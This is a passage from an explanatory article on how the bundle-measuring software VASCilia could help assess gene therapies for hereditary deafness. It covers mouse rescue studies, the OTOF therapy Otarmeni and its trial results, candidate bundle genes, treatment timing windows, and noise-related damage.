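Ivanchenko and colleagues then tried version 4 in two harder cases: mice that lose the gene while their bundles are forming, and mice with R245X, a common human mutation that prevents them from ever making the protein. They injected all the mice within about a day of birth.

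| Mice | Hearing after treatment | Fully rescued bundles |
|---|---|---|
| Late loss of the gene | Close to normal, except at high pitches | 77–88% in the apex and middle, 44–53% at the base |
| Early loss | Improved by about 50 decibels | Not reported |
| R245X mutation | Improved by up to 40 decibels | 6–18% of inner and 7–12% of outer hair cells |

In the mice with late loss, fewer bundles recovered at the base of the cochlea, which detects high-pitched sound, and high-pitched hearing recovered least.

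The mice with R245X had no more fully restored bundles than the *Eps8* mice, yet their hearing improved. This is probably because around 70% of their bundles were partly restored, and about 80% of their hair cells took up a dye that enters through working ion channels. A partly restored bundle could therefore still detect sound. In the *Eps8* mice, the channels had worked even before treatment, and the remaining faults lay elsewhere. The share of fully restored bundles can help compare two treatments for the same mutation, but it is a poor way to compare treatments for different mutations.

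"Fully rescued" and "partly rescued" are broad categories, and two people may draw the line between them differently. VASCilia could give each bundle continuous measurements, an angle and a texture score, and researchers could test which of these best predicts the hearing of that ear. Researchers in the R245X study examined the bundles at six days of age but tested hearing at 35 days, so nobody could match the two ear by ear. Measuring the bundles straight after the hearing test would solve this.

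VASCilia would be less useful for the central result, the return of the tip links, which Ivanchenko and colleagues confirmed with an electron microscope.

### The children who can now hear

Gene therapy has already given hearing to some children born deaf, and in UC San Diego's announcement Manor calls this a big motivation for developing VASCilia. The successful treatments in people replace *OTOF*, the gene for the protein otoferlin.

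On 23 April 2026, the FDA approved the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss, Regeneron's Otarmeni, previously known as DB-OTO. It is for children and adults who have two faulty copies of *OTOF*, severe-to-profound or profound hearing loss, working outer hair cells and no cochlear implant in the ear to be treated. A surgeon infuses two viruses into the cochlea, each carrying part of the gene, and the parts join inside the cell.

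The trial treated 24 children aged 10 months to 16 years. Liang reports that 16 of the 20 children with results at 24 weeks could hear tones at 70 decibels or quieter on average, and that 14 had a measurable brainstem response to clicks at 90 decibels or less. The trial had no untreated control group, but records of more than 200 people with *OTOF* deafness show that their hearing doesn't improve on its own.

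Some patients did much better than the 70-decibel target. The commentary *Sound effects* summarises an earlier analysis of 12 patients, three of whom reached normal hearing within six months. UW Otolaryngology's *FDA Approves First and Only Gene Therapy for Genetic Hearing Loss* puts the share at 42% after longer follow-up. That would fit five of the original 12 patients, but it can't be a share of the 20 patients above, since eight would be 40% and nine would be 45%.

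A larger trial of a different *OTOF* therapy also went well. According to the review *Comorbid Auditory and Visual Dysfunction*, Jiang and colleagues (2026) treated 42 people, aged from under one to 32, at eight centres and followed some for up to two and a half years. They classed 38 (90%) as having recovered hearing. This doesn't show that their therapy is better than Otarmeni, because the two trials may have defined success differently.

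In August 2026, Children's Wisconsin became the first US centre to give Otarmeni as an approved product, treating two children, according to WVBO-FM's *Children's Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026). A competitor, Sensorion, had ended its own *OTOF* programme in June, as Jensen (2026) reports in *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*.

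The FDA granted accelerated approval, so Regeneron still has to show that the benefit lasts and that it helps with speech and quality of life. *OTOF* deafness is also rare. Liang gives an incidence of 50 in 3.6 million US births, or one in 72,000.

### Why bundle measurements would miss the benefit

Otoferlin works at the opposite end of the cell from the bundle. The inner hair cell signals to the nerve when small packets of transmitter at the bottom of the cell merge with its membrane and release their contents. Otoferlin makes this possible. Without it, the bundle still detects sound and the cell responds, but no signal reaches the nerve.

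Jonathon Whitton, who now heads genetic medicines at Regeneron, previously worked at the start-up Decibel Therapeutics. On the podcast Science Meets the Sound Booth, he explains that Decibel chose otoferlin as its first target partly because the cells all seem to be present, the ear's structure seems intact, and only one protein is missing from one type of cell. The condition for treatment also suggests that the structure is intact, because outer hair cells can't work normally without functioning bundles.

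VASCilia should therefore measure much the same heights and angles before and after a successful *OTOF* treatment. The brainstem response shows the benefit directly. VASCilia also did not help get this treatment into trials, because the treatment's developers applied to the FDA in September 2022 to begin testing it in people, 21 months before the first VASCilia preprint.

The software could still help look for harm. Version 7 of the shortened *PCDH15* gene damaged normal ears, and Liang lists abnormal otoacoustic emissions among the common side effects in the Otarmeni trial. These emissions come from the outer hair cells, which the therapy isn't meant to change. Liang doesn't say what caused the abnormalities, and the side effects were generally temporary. But in animal tests of a new virus or dose, measuring the outer hair cells' bundles could show whether the treatment had damaged them.

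### Genes that do act in the bundle

Wang, Moser and Petit (2026), in *OTOF Gene Therapy*, call *OTOF* a "pathfinder" for treating other kinds of hereditary deafness. Several of the next candidates act in the bundle, where VASCilia has more to measure:

| Gene | What its protein does | What VASCilia could show |
|---|---|---|
| *EPS8*, *MYO15A*, *WHRN* | Helps the tallest stereocilia grow | Whether the bundle reaches normal height |
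| *CDH23*, *PCDH15* | Forms the tip link | Disorder and wrong angles, but not the link |
| *TMC1* | Needed for the current through the ion channels | Perhaps little, if only the shorter rows shrink |
| *STRC* | Helps attach outer bundles to the tectorial membrane | Not whether the bundle is attached |

*CLIC5* is another candidate. Mice without it have disorganised bundles that are too long, the opposite of the fault seen with *EPS8*. In *AAV gene therapy rescues hearing and balance*, a working copy of the gene restored the bundles to an even length and distinct rows. Bundle height would be a natural outcome measure here too, and shorter bundles would indicate success.

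Timing is a bigger obstacle for these genes than it was for *OTOF*. A missing synapse protein can be replaced years later if the cell stays healthy, which may explain why *OTOF* therapy has worked even in adults. A bundle that never formed properly is harder to repair. In Jeng and colleagues' *Eps8* mice, injection one or two days after birth restored bundles at the apex, while injection on day three restored almost none. They also cite therapies that restored little or no hearing in mice. These targeted the genes for whirlin and clarin-1, which also act in the bundle before birth.

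Mice are born with immature ears, whereas humans can hear before birth. Ivanchenko and colleagues place the start of human hearing at 18 weeks of pregnancy and estimate that the window for treating Usher 1F deafness may close about a week earlier. Milder mutations that cause later hearing loss may leave more time. For patients with the severe form, the researchers consider the slowly developing blindness a more promising first target than the deafness.

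VASCilia could help find out when the treatment window closes. Hair cells mature earlier at the base of the cochlea than at the apex, so a newborn mouse's cochlea contains cells at a range of stages. After an *Eps8* injection, there should be a point along the spiral beyond which bundles no longer recover. Measuring every bundle from base to apex would locate that point, and repeating the experiment with injections on different days would show how fast it moves. Researchers could then test whether a stronger virus or an added drug keeps the window open longer. The experiment suits the software because it needs many height measurements and the heights of recovered and unrecovered bundles differ greatly.

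### Noise and ageing

Far more people lose hearing from noise and age than from any of these mutations. Manor says that after such damage, the bundles tend to lose their normal pattern, with some becoming longer and others shorter. His group wants to understand exactly how this happens. Kassim adds that bundles can also become misaligned.

For these questions, the spread of heights and angles matters more than their averages. Measuring all the bundles would reveal a wider spread and show whether it starts in one row or region. Measuring a few hand-picked bundles might miss this, especially if the observer avoids the ones that are hard to measure.

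VASCilia would miss some of the damage. It measures only one height per bundle, so it could overlook uneven stereocilia. The gaps that noise leaves in the actin core may not change the bundle's outline at all. The tool can't outline bundles that have disappeared, so researchers would also need to count the missing cells.

A useful noise study would test each mouse's hearing before the exposure and again some weeks later, then dissect the ear and measure the bundles in the region that responds to each pitch. If disordered bundles predicted the remaining hearing loss better than the number of dead cells did, that would support Cortada and colleagues' argument that bundles often fail before cells die, and give drug developers a reason to look for treatments that repair surviving bundles.
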